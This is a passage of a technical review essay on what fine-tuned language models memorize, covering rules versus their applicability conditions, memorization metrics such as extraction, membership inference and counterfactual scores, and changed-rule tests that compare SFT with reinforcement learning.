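# What fine-tuned language models memorize: rules, the conditions for applying them, and individual training examples

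## What a model could retain from its training examples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the further training of a pretrained language model on examples that pair a prompt with a desired response. The pretrained model has already learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. SFT uses the same training procedure on the new examples, adjusting the model's weights until the desired response becomes likely when the model is given the prompt.

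Training pushes down a quantity called the loss, which Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, define as a negative log-likelihood. For a training set of $N$ examples it comes to

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,t-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the prompt of example $i$, $T_i$ is the length of its response in tokens, and $y_{i,t}$ is the response's token at position $t$. $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to that token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the response. If the response is the single token "5" and the model assigns it a probability of 0.5, the example adds about 0.69 to the sum; at a probability of 0.99, it adds about 0.01. In data for teaching reasoning, the response usually contains a chain of thought (reasoning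 steps written out before the answer), and those tokens count toward the sum in the same way as the tokens of the answer.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which is expensive for a large model and leaves behind a complete new copy of it for each task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$, of size $d \times k$, and adds a product of two thin matrices:

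$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The matrix $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Because $B$ starts at zero, the model is identical to the pretrained model when fine-tuning begins. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, a rank of 4 reduced the saved fine-tuning result from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Even a rank-1 LoRA adapter probably has room for individual examples. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* puts such an adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model at 3 million trainable weights. It also cites an estimate that networks can store about 2 bits per weight, and a typical loss of around 1 bit per token. By these figures, the adapter could store about 6 million tokens, or thousands of worked solutions. The same experiments found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets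 and falls behind once the data exceed the adapter's capacity. Equal loss doesn't imply equal weights, however, and *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure. A finding about one method may therefore not carry over to the other.

Researchers usually compare SFT with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Thinking Machines estimates that a model learns about one bit of information per response from policy-gradient training, the common form of reinforcement learning, while the amount it can learn from supervised training grows with the number of tokens.

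### Why a low loss leaves the question open

Take a small training set of questions about triangles. Each question gives two sides, says that they meet at a right angle B, and asks for the third side. The answers follow from the Pythagorean theorem, $c = \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, which holds on the condition that B is 90 degrees. Sides of 3 and 4 give 5. At 60 degrees the theorem no longer applies, and the general formula

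$$c^2 = a^2 + b^2 - 2ab\cos B$$

gives $25 - 12 = 13$, so the third side is $\sqrt{13}$, about 3.61.

Suppose the training items are the triangles 3-4-5, 5-12-13 and 7-24-25. At least five functions can bring the loss on the answers to zero: a lookup table with three entries, adding one to the longer of the two given sides, squaring and adding any two sides that appear in a question, squaring and adding whenever the words "right angle" appear, and checking that B is 90 degrees before applying the theorem. A new right triangle with sides 6 and 8 rules out the lookup table and adding one, which gives 9 where the answer is 10. The other three functions remain possible, and they differ only on a triangle where B is not 90 degrees. An in-distribution test has cases drawn like the training data and contains no such triangle, so only an out-of-distribution test, with cases that differ from the training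 data in some stated way, can include one.

Minimizing the loss on written-out reasoning does not by itself guarantee that a model internalizes causal structure instead of exploiting surface correlations, although Yu and colleagues write that training on long chains of thought compels it to. Steps such as "9 + 16 = 25" rule out the add-one function, which never produces the squares. But a lookup table can store the steps as well as the answer, and the words "right angle" can trigger the whole written solution as easily as they trigger a number.

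Machine-learning researchers call this situation underspecification, meaning that the data do not single out one solution. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) produces it deliberately by training several models to perform alike on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. It also happens unintentionally. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. On held-out sentences similar to the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested pairs with the subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0%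 to 66.2%, where guessing gives 50%. A copy that scores 0% behaves as if a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words, a rule that often gives the right answer in the training data.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found a similar spread in a much more tightly controlled experiment. They pretrained 278 small models on strings stating geometric relations among 5,175 cities, changing only the random seed, and the final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines joining cities. The cities came from two regions, but all four cities in any one question came from the same region. The median model reached 0.89 accuracy on held-out single-region questions. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and models that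 never generalized fitted the single-region questions as well as models that generalized.

The two studies differ on where the random variation between models comes from. Yang and Park found that the pretraining seed mattered far more than the fine-tuning seed, except in a group of borderline models. The BERT copies all started from the same pretrained weights, yet their results still varied widely. Perhaps BERT was also a borderline case.

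Varied training data can also make a cue harder to rely on. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) varied how strongly training tied particular tokens to particular roles, then reversed the assignments at test. Models trained on a vocabulary of 100 tokens passed when training had not tied tokens to roles, and failed when it had tied them completely. Models trained on a larger vocabulary passed at every strength tested.

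### Five kinds of retained content

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* that most analyses examine whether a model memorizes or how much, and that few examine what it memorizes, in particular whether it has learned rules and the conditions for applying them. For the triangle problem, there are at least five possible answers to what a model has memorized.

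A model may retain the instance, which is this question and its answer, 5. It may retain a surface shortcut, a cue that predicts the training answers but isn't the reason they are right. Here the cue is the phrase "right angle", which triggers the squaring and adding. It may retain the rule without its applicability condition, and square and add for every triangle. Or it may retain the rule with the condition, and use the theorem only if B is 90 degrees.

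The fifth possibility, a rule with listed exceptions, is easy to overlook. Suppose a researcher wants to teach the condition and adds one counterexample to the training data: a triangle with sides 3 and 4, angle B at 60 degrees, and answer 3.61. The model can fit this example by learning how the answer depends on the angle. It can also keep applying the Pythagorean theorem to every other triangle and store this one case separately.

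The table gives the prediction for a model that retains only one kind of content. A near-miss is a case that looks like those the rule covers but breaks one of its conditions. The training data contains only right triangles in every row but the exceptions row, where the researcher has added the 60-degree counterexample.

| What the model retains | Training item: 3 and 4, right angle at B | New valid item: 6 and 8, right angle at B | Near-miss: 3 and 4, B is 60° | Near-miss with the cue: 3 and 4, B is 60°, "30° short of a right angle" |
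|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Correct answer) | 5 | 10 | 3.61 | 3.61 |
| The instance | 5 | No stored answer | 5 if a loose match is enough, otherwise no stored answer | 5 if a loose match is enough, otherwise no stored answer |
| A surface shortcut | 5 | 10 | No prediction, since the cue is absent | 5 |
| The rule without its condition | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| The rule with its condition | 5 | 10 | Not 5; 3.61 if the model also has the general formula | Not 5; 3.61 if the model also has the general formula |
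| The rule with listed exceptions | 5 | 10 | 3.61 | 3.61 if the match survives the new wording, otherwise 5 |

The training item can't be used to tell the rows apart, and no other column is enough on its own. An answer of 5 on the plain near-miss fits both a loosely matched instance and a rule without its condition, but the 6-and-8 triangle distinguishes the two. A model that relies on the phrase "right angle" may answer the plain near-miss correctly but fail when a near-miss contains the phrase. A stored exception looks the same as a learned condition until the model is tested on a new near-miss, such as a triangle with sides of 6 and 8 meeting at 60 degrees. The correct answer there is $\sqrt{52}$, about 7.21, but a model that has only a list of exceptions gives 10.

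The specific wrong answer a model gives also matters. A model that answers 4.2 for the 60-degree triangle may have correctly avoided the theorem and then made a mistake in the trigonometry, whereas an answer of 5 suggests that it applied the theorem. Marking both answers as wrong loses this distinction. Passing the test is not conclusive either. *Predicting is not Understanding* warns that when the data fit more than one solution, a model can do well out of distribution by accident and still fail unexpectedly later.

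A model that has learned a rule and the condition for applying it can still fail if it doesn't match the variables in the rule to the right objects in the problem, a step called role binding. For example, if a right triangle has a longest side of 5 and another side of 3, the missing side is 4. A model that treats 3 and 5 as the two shorter sides gets $\sqrt{34}$, about 5.83. Peng and colleagues report such errors alongside failures to check a theorem's premises.

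These kinds of content can coexist in one model. It may recall 3-4-5 and compute 6-8-10, getting both right. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 40,000 four-digit additions, after replacing 5% of the sums with random wrong ones. The trained models reproduced the wrong sums almost perfectly and still added unseen numbers correctly, so they had kept both the rule and its exceptions. Earlier, around step 4,000, they had given the *right* sums for nearly all the corrupted items, although the training data never contained those answers, so the models learned the rule first and the exceptions later. Because these were tiny networks trained from scratch, the result shows what is possible more than what happens when someone fine-tunes a large model.

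A large model's pretraining data very likely included the Pythagorean theorem, so fine-tuning may change when the model uses the theorem without teaching it anything about triangles. Only a comparison with the same model before fine-tuning can show whether fine-tuning taught the theorem or just changed when the model uses it.

### What "memorization" means in different papers

Writers use "memorization" to refer to almost any row of that table. In its narrowest sense, it means verbatim reproduction. The standard test, as *FictionalQA* (2025) describes it, is to split a training text into a prefix and a suffix, prompt the model with the prefix, and check whether it produces the suffix exactly. The paper distinguishes this from factual memorization, where the model reproduces the same content in different words, and stylistic memorization, where it reproduces similar formatting and phrasing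 with different content. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) requires only that the output contain information from some training suffix, as judged by a similarity measure. Instance recall, the reproduction of a particular training example or its answer, belongs in this group.

A model that reproduces a training text has not necessarily memorized it. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, give the example of counting from 1 to 1000, which a model can do without that exact string having been in its training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore count a training sequence as memorized if the model assigns it an unusually high probability compared with similar sequences that were not in its training data. They use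 "extraction" more narrowly, to mean getting the model to produce a memorized sequence by prompting it. Some memorized sequences can't be reliably extracted with any prompt.

Counterfactual memorization compares training runs. If $M(f, x)$ measures how well a model $f$ does on example $x$, then

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(f_S, x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}[M(f_{S'}, x)]$$

where $f_S$ is a model trained on dataset $S$. The score is the average benefit of having had $x$ in the training data. A model that has the theorem answers 5 for the 3-4 triangle whether or not that triangle was in its training set, so the score is near zero, even though a test that only matches strings would count the answer as memorized. The price is many training runs, and, as *SoK* (2023) points out, the result describes a model architecture on average and no model in particular.

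Ghosh and colleagues add a stricter version, contextual memorization, which begins only when the model's loss on an example falls below the lowest loss it would reach on that example in a training run that leaves the example out. When they applied three measures to the same training runs, the most frequent of three strings was memorized first under a fixed loss threshold but last under both the counterfactual and contextual measures. Whether models memorize repeated examples sooner can thus depend on how memorization is defined.

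Other papers use "memorization" for things that involve no stored text. *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* (Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov, 2022) distinguishes example-level memorization, of individual items and their labels, from heuristic memorization, which means learning shortcuts. One network in the paper learned to classify images of digits by colour because colour correlated with the label. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extends the term further, to models that apply a learned technique without checking whether it still fits. In one problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the chance that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the altered version, the three present in a set order and each must sit next to the previous presenter, which lowers the chance to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the new question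 to the old one and answered 1/12, which in the table's terms is a rule without its condition.

Peng and colleagues' complaint that few ask what a model memorizes is a little too strong in general, since people have distinguished kinds of memorization for years. It is fairer for applicability conditions, which most of these definitions omit. Peng and colleagues also use the word in the most unusual way, because they recommend memorizing, provided the model memorizes theorems. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu and colleagues, 2025) instead contrasts memorization with generalization in its title. A model that answers 5 for the 60-degree triangle, in wording absent from its training data, may well have memorized something by Huang and colleagues' definition, though not by the prefix-and-suffix test.

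## Measuring recall of training text

Memorization in its narrowest sense, verbatim reproduction, is also the easiest kind to measure. In the prefix-and-suffix test, the model continues the prefix by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step, and a program compares the continuation with the suffix. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, call a suffix $k$-extractable if the model produces it exactly from a prefix of $k$ tokens. The memorization rate is then

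$$\text{Mem} = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of } k\text{-extractable suffixes}}{\text{number of training samples}}$$

The recall test used prefixes of 12, 16 and 20 tokens and suffixes of 20 tokens. Shorter prefixes often occur in several different texts, and longer ones would have ruled out many of the samples. The test doesn't work on a triangle problem whose whole response is "5", because a model could produce that token for many reasons. The response must be too long to produce by chance, such as a written-out solution.

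Exact matching gives no credit to a continuation with one wrong word, so Slack and Al Moubayed also measure partial recall with n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. For each sample $i$ they take the fraction $M_i$ of n-grams that match between continuation and suffix, in any order, and average over the dataset $D$:

$$n\text{-gram Mem} = \frac{100}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} M_i$$

One way to measure recall is to count how many runs of 4, 5 and 6 tokens in a model's continuation match the training text. A 20-token suffix contains 48 such runs. One wrong token in the middle breaks 15 of them, so the continuation scores 69%, while exact matching would give it zero.

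Slack and Al Moubayed fine-tuned eight models, with 1.4 to 70 billion weights, on up to 5,000 samples for up to eight epochs (passes through the data). The extraction rate averaged 12.2% for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights and 25.7% for Llama 3 with 70 billion. Much of the recall appeared in the first few epochs, often before performance on held-out data had peaked.

Samples that were about to become extractable mostly had clearly higher n-gram overlap scores in the preceding epoch than samples that never did. This is partly because a continuation one word short of an exact match already scores high, and a difference between group medians doesn't mean that the score reliably identifies individual samples. The score was still useful for deciding when to stop training. Stopping once the average score passed 20 cut the extraction rate from about 18% to 8%, averaged over six models, but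 left task performance 7.8% below the best achieved.

### Recall by task, and recall that was already there

*Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that recall depends heavily on the task. The researchers prompted publicly available fine-tuned models with the beginnings of 10,000 training inputs. They used a search engine to find training suffixes similar to the models' outputs and a plagiarism detector to judge whether they matched, so paraphrases and condensed versions counted. The recall rate was 20.7% for a news summarization model and 19.6% for a medical dialogue model, but only 0.1% and 0.3% for two question-answering models and zero for the translation and sentiment models. Verbatim matches were rare, at 1.3% for summarization and 0.1% for dialogue.

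The tasks had been tested on different datasets, so Zeng and colleagues trained T5-base on the same clothing reviews twice, once to summarize them and once to classify them. The summarizer reproduced more of the reviews. They attribute this to a summarizer needing nearly everything in its input, while a classifier can rely on a few words.

A simpler reason to expect low scores from a classifier is that Zeng and colleagues looked for the training *inputs*, but a sentiment classifier is trained only to output labels. It could have stored the fact that one particular review is positive, which is instance recall in the sense used here, and still score 0%.

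The near-zero rates for question answering don't hold generally either. Slack and Al Moubayed used newer models and a different test, and found rates of 9.7% to 20.8% on question-answering data. Every model still had a lower rate on question answering than on summarization.

Some of the recall also predates fine-tuning. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned T5-base to summarize news, its recall rate was 22.3%, but the pretrained model had already scored 14.0% on the same prompts, so fine-tuning can account for only about 8 percentage points. For medical dialogue, the rate rose from 1.6% to 8.3%, so most of the recall appeared only after fine-tuning.

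Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, had the same problem with a test designed for multiple-choice questions. They removed one of the four answer options from a training question and asked the model to supply another. On the MedMCQA exam questions, a fine-tuned model called Med-Llama-3 regenerated the exact missing option 18.1% of the time. Only 0.19% of its continuations contained a 30-token match with the training text, so looking for long verbatim matches had missed some recall. But the general-purpose Llama 3 baseline also regenerated the missing option 14.2% of the time, perhaps because a model with medical knowledge can guess a plausible wrong answer. On a second exam set, MedQA, the gap was wider, at 15.0% against 6.5%.

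The baseline is imperfect because Meta has not published Llama 3's fine-tuning data, which may include the exam questions. Li and colleagues therefore added the original LLaMA chat model, whose fine-tuning data is public and includes neither exam. It scored 6.0% and 2.8%, but it is an older and weaker model, so it may simply be worse at guessing.

The same study reports that fine-tuned models kept about 70% of the exact content memorized earlier, a figure that is easy to misread. It covers content from continued pretraining, a stage of next-token training on medical documents before SFT, and does not measure recall of the fine-tuning examples. It is also an overlap: the number of passages the model could recall both before and after fine-tuning, divided by the number it could recall at either time. For clinical guidelines and 50-token prompts, 71.8% of the passages recalled at either time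 were recalled at both, 19.0% only before fine-tuning and 9.2% only after. The share of earlier recall that survived is therefore $71.8 / (71.8 + 19.0)$, or 79%. With 500-token prompts, the overlap was 87% and the surviving share 93%. For abstracts of medical papers, the overlap was lower, between 50% and 76%.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 10,000 hospital records to suggest diagnoses. With 50-token prompts, the share of records for which Med-Llama-3 reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens rose from zero to 4.6%. With 500-token prompts it rose from 8.8% to 30.5%, so the measured memorization rate depends heavily on prompt length. Recall rose sharply by the third or fourth epoch, while diagnostic accuracy on new patients kept improving until the seventh. Ghosh and colleagues saw something similar in models trained on artificial languages with known grammars. Those models often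 performed best on unseen strings after they had memorized many of the training strings. A high recall score is therefore poor evidence that a model has failed to learn a rule.

### Recognizing an example without reciting it

A model can carry a trace of a training example that it can't reproduce. Membership inference looks for such traces by asking whether a given text was in the training data. In the basic version, the tester computes the model's loss on the text and guesses "yes" if the loss is below a cutoff. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, uses perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

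$$P = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means that the model assigned a probability of 1 to every token. Ordinary sentences have low perplexity whether or not a model has trained on them, so it helps to compare the fine-tuned model with its base model. If fine-tuning lowers perplexity much more on one text than on similar texts outside the training set, this suggests that the text was in the training set.

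A related method needs a planted secret. The experimenter inserts one sequence $r$ into the training data, then ranks it by likelihood among all the sequences $R$ that could have been inserted. Its exposure is

$$\text{Exposure}(r) = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}(r)$$

With 1,024 candidates, a secret that ranks first has an exposure of 10, and one that ranks 512th has an exposure of 1. Savine fine-tuned Llama 2 with LoRA on reports of adverse drug events and found that higher LoRA ranks increased memorization, with diminishing returns. Adapting the attention layers' value and output matrices led to more memorization than adapting their query and key matrices.

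Membership inference can identify many training texts that extraction misses. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a loss cutoff identified training texts with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although prefix prompts extracted none of them. Membership inference is also limited, because a lower loss on a training example shows that the example affected the model, but not whether the model stored the answer or only learned the topic slightly better.

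### Training with and without the example

Counterfactual memorization measures how much, on average, including an example in the training data changes a model's performance on it. This measure comes closest to identifying what caused the recall. Retraining once per example would be impractical for a large dataset, so Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, trained a set of models on random subsets of the data and reused all of them for every example. For each example, they subtracted the average performance of the models that had not trained on it from the average of those that had.

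The study used 400 models per dataset, each trained from scratch on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models were trained on any given document and about 300 were not. Performance was the share of tokens a model predicted correctly given the true preceding text, and a document's score was the difference in average performance between the two groups. A news item in capital letters scored 0.65. A stock-market notice produced from a template scored 0.04, because the models not trained on it were still trained on many similar notices.

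A low score can also mean that the models learned nothing from a document. The hardest documents, many of them badly formatted or in foreign languages, scored low because even the models trained on them predicted them poorly. A low score suggests generalization only if both groups of models perform well.

Few people can afford 400 training runs. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a substitute that needs only the finished model. They start from Bayes' rule for a prefix $p$ and a suffix $s$:

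$$P(s \mid p) = \frac{P(p \mid s)\,P(s)}{P(p)}$$

Extraction tests measure $P(s \mid p)$, which can be high just because $s$ is common. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that placeholder name appears so often. Their metric therefore requires both a high $P(s \mid p)$ and a high ratio $P(s \mid p)/P(s)$, where $P(s)$ is the average probability of the suffix after randomly chosen training prefixes. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier criteria would label as memorized did not have a high enough ratio. The metric correlated with counterfactual memorization at 0.71, but this was measured on only 50 examples.

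For rules, the substitute is worse than that correlation suggests. A model that can calculate $2^{100}$ gives the 31 digits of the answer a high probability after the question and almost none after a random prefix, so the ratio is enormous and the answer counts as memorized. Its counterfactual memorization would be close to zero, as it is for the 3-4 triangle when the model has learned the theorem. The substitute filters out common text, but correctly computed answers are usually uncommon, so it doesn't filter them out.

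### Invented facts

The *FictionalQA* dataset addresses the problem of prior knowledge by using invented facts. GPT-4o wrote 100 short premises for fictional events, then expanded each into a structured fact sheet of people, places and dates. From each sheet it wrote 15 documents, for a total of 1,500: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts per sheet. The initial set had five questions per document, or 7,500 in total. Removing duplicates and questions that GPT-4o could answer without the document left 3,036.

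The dataset lets experimenters measure verbatim recall separately from use of the facts. They test recall by asking for the last 50 tokens of a document, and use of the facts by asking multiple-choice questions that never appear in training. They can also hold out some documents about every event, one style of document, or a third of the events altogether. During fine-tuning, 5% of the samples were fiction and the rest ordinary web text, because the models seemed to go straight to verbatim memorization when fiction made up 50% or more.

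Before training, models reproduced almost none of the endings, and they never improved on held-out documents. On training documents, exact reproduction rose with repetition. Multiple-choice accuracy improved within the first five epochs, well before the strongest models had memorized all the endings. Training on web text alone produced no such improvement. So far, learning the facts looks clearly separate from memorizing the wording and seems to happen first.

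Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions about events in the training data rose from 31.9% to 45.3%, a gain of 13.4 points. On questions about held-out events, which the model had never seen, it rose from 30.5% to 43.4%, a gain of 12.9 points. Almost all of the improvement on the training events therefore came from something other than knowing the facts.

It is less clear what the models learned that raised their accuracy on both seen and unseen events. One possible explanation is a flaw in the questions, whose wrong options came from the answers to other questions. The phrase "Western and Eastern" was an option in almost a third of them, even when the question was who discovered a phenomenon, and the untrained model often ranked it first. Learning to avoid that phrase raises accuracy on any event, which is the kind of shortcut the dataset was built to exclude. But the gains on seen and unseen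 events stayed close to each other when the experimenters set those cases aside, and simple word overlap between the documents didn't explain the gains either. The experimenters conclude that the models learned mostly from general patterns in the fiction.

Training on the fact sheets alone gave the opposite pattern. The sheets list the facts as plainly as possible, and the models soon fitted them with a loss near zero. Yet their answers improved only a little, less than with any other training. Because there were only about 66 sheets, the models saw each one many more times than they saw each document, so the comparison can't show whether the plain wording or the repetition was responsible.

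### Counting memorization in bits

Morris and colleagues try to split what a model has retained into two quantities. *Unintended memorization* is information about the particular training set, and *generalization* is information about the process that produced the data. They measure both by compression. A model that gives a text $x$ probability $p(x)$ can encode it in $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, so a better prediction means a shorter code. Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained model and $\theta$ a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the data. The unintended memorization of $x$ is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond what the reference already achieves:

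$$\text{mem}_U(x) = -\log_2 p(x \mid \theta) + \log_2 \max\{p(x \mid \hat\theta),\, p(x \mid \theta)\}$$

If the reference gives a text a probability of 1/1024 and the trained model gives it 1/2, the saving is 9 bits. If the reference gives the text at least as high a probability as the trained model does, the saving is zero.

Random data is a good first case because there is nothing general to learn. Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every sequence contained exactly 704 bits. As the datasets grew, the total that a model stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. This figure may not hold in other settings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same approach with random labels and got 0.78 bits per weight. The earlier estimate for a rank-1 LoRA adapter used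 2 bits per weight, which is between these two figures, but neither of them comes from an adapter.

On real text, models began to do better on unseen samples only once the training data exceeded their capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store examples one by one has to share information between them. With a large enough dataset, free of duplicates, the extraction rate for training texts fell to almost exactly the rate for texts outside the training set, and Morris and colleagues attribute all the remaining extractions to generalization. Fine-tuning sets are usually far smaller than the model's capacity, so if their explanation is right, limited capacity alone would not force a model to learn the rule, though a pretrained model may already have learned it.

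How much counts as unintended memorization depends on the reference model. A trained model that answers $2^{100}$ correctly has memorized nothing unintended if the reference can do arithmetic, but the same answer counts as about 103 bits of unintended memorization if the reference can only guess digits. Morris and colleagues used a larger model trained on more of the same kind of text as their reference. For a fine-tuned model, a better reference than the model before fine-tuning would be one fine-tuned on other examples of the same rule. If the reference were the model before fine-tuning, any rule that fine-tuning taught would count as memorization of the dataset.

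Even with an ideal reference model, the formula measures how much information a model has memorized, not which rule it has learned. If the training set contains only right triangles, a model that squares and adds for every triangle can get the same score in bits as one that first checks the angle. If the phrase "right angle" predicts the answer throughout the data, a reference model trained on that data may also use this shortcut, and the formula then subtracts it as general knowledge.

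A model can misapply a rule whether or not it can recite its training text. The BERT copies that McCoy, Min and Linzen trained output only a label, so an extraction test can't recover training text from them, yet some of them still predicted that one sentence implies another because the two shared words. Another model could recite "in a right triangle, the square of the hypotenuse equals the sum of the squares of the other two sides" word for word, then answer 5 for the third side of a triangle whose other sides, 3 and 4, meet at 60 degrees. Its extraction score would be perfect, and only a question about a triangle without a right angle would expose the mistake.

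## Changing the rule in the prompt

In a changed-instruction test, researchers train a model on a task whose prompt states a rule, then test it with a different rule in the prompt and the rest of the task unchanged. A model that follows the stated rule should adapt at once, but one that learned to always apply the training rule will keep using it. This test is easier than the triangle without a right angle, where the model has to notice for itself that the rule no longer applies, because here the new rule is in the prompt. Much of the argument over whether SFT "memorizes" started from a test of this kind.

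### Cards and compass directions

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran the test on two tasks with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images. In one task, a card game called GeneralPoints, the model sees four playing cards and must write a formula that equals 24, using each card's value exactly once. J, Q and K all counted as 10 in the training prompt but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test prompt, and every test hand contained at least one of them.

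The hand J, 4, 2, 8 makes 24 by addition when J is worth 10 (10 + 4 + 2 + 8). If J is worth 11 instead, the sum is 25, but (11 − 8) × 4 × 2 makes 24. A model that still counts J as 10 after the rule changes writes the sum and fails.

In the other task, the model navigates real city streets, which are described in text or shown in photographs. It follows a list of directions such as "First, turn left to face east" and chooses an action at each point. In training, it had to name turns by compass direction (north, northeast and so on), but in the test it could use only left, right, slightly left and slightly right.

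All the models started from the same checkpoint, which had already gone through some SFT. Chu and colleagues then continued with either more SFT on expert answers or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation and only the original rule. These are the results under the changed rule:

| Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
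| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card figures are the share of hands solved within five attempts, with feedback after each attempt. The navigation figures are the share of individual steps that the model got right. In every row, SFT lowered the score and reinforcement learning raised it. On cards, even the model trained with reinforcement learning failed on 85% of the hands. Its improvement grew with the number of attempts, from about 0.5 percentage points with one attempt to 6 points with ten.

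A failure in the card game doesn't always mean that the model kept the old rule. In an example printed in the paper, the hand is A, 3, K, 6, and the model follows the new rule by counting K as 13 but gets the arithmetic wrong, offering (1 + 6) × 3 + 13, which is 34. The test hands also contain numbers above 10, which never occur in training, so a model could read every rule correctly and still do worse on them. The prompts may also have been flawed, because the printed test prompts list the new values of the face cards in the task description, but the face cards are still counted as 10 in the lines on output format.

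The navigation result need not mean that the model lost spatial skill, because the directions contain the answer under both rules. For "turn left to face east", the correct answer is "east" under the old rule and "left" under the new one, so the model only has to pick a different word from the same sentence. In one printed failure, the direction is to turn right to face northwest, and a heavily fine-tuned model answers "northwest", which is not on the list of permitted actions. A score as low as 1.3% may also exaggerate the damage, because a route ends after two failed attempts at a step and the printed routes all open with a turn. A model that gets only the turns wrong might never reach a forward step, which is the same action under both rules.

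Chu and colleagues define memorization narrowly, as the ability to generate near-exact copies of training examples. The changed-instruction test detects something closer to a rule learned without its condition, not this kind of copying. The model continues to treat J as 10 when the prompt no longer gives it that value.

Chu and colleagues tested whether SFT itself causes the drop in performance by fine-tuning on more varied data, which included mistaken attempts and the feedback on them. Performance under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that the cause was SFT, not the data. But the face cards kept the same values throughout this data, so the model didn't need to use the rule in the prompt during training.

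Reinforcement learning could not restore the model's ability to use the new directions when it started from a checkpoint that had gone through so much SFT that it got under 1% of steps right with them. This makes sense if training under the old rule rewards only compass directions and so gives the model no reason to start using "left" again. Where reinforcement learning did help, it may have preserved and strengthened an ability to follow the prompt that the starting checkpoint still had.

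### Frozen prompts and fake environments

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang et al., 2025) attributes the failure to the training prompts. Every prompt in the card game contained the same sentence about face cards, so a model could reach a low loss while ignoring it and treating J as 10 everywhere. The paper calls this the frozen-prompt hypothesis. As with a training set that contains only right triangles, the data fit two rules equally well, "J is worth 10" and "J is worth whatever the prompt gives".

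They repeated the card experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 10,000 of Chu and colleagues' training examples. Some of their tests set all the face cards to 5 or 7. Ordinary cards already have those values, so the tests change the rule without making the arithmetic unfamiliar. They also added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The training prompts called the moves up, down, left and right, and the test prompts renamed them with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols.

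During fine-tuning, accuracy under the new rules typically rose briefly and then fell to almost zero, except for Qwen on cards. To find out whether the models had stopped following the rules or could no longer solve the puzzles, Lin and colleagues measured the validity of each response. A Sokoban response is valid if the move is on the list in the prompt. A card response is valid if it gives the face cards their new values and forms a legal formula, even if the result isn't 24. With J worth 5, the response 5 + 4 + 2 + 8 is valid, although it makes 19, and 10 + 4 + 2 + 8 is invalid because it counts J as 10. Validity was high at the start of fine-tuning and then dropped quickly, so the models could follow the new rules at first, and fine-tuning trained them to stop.

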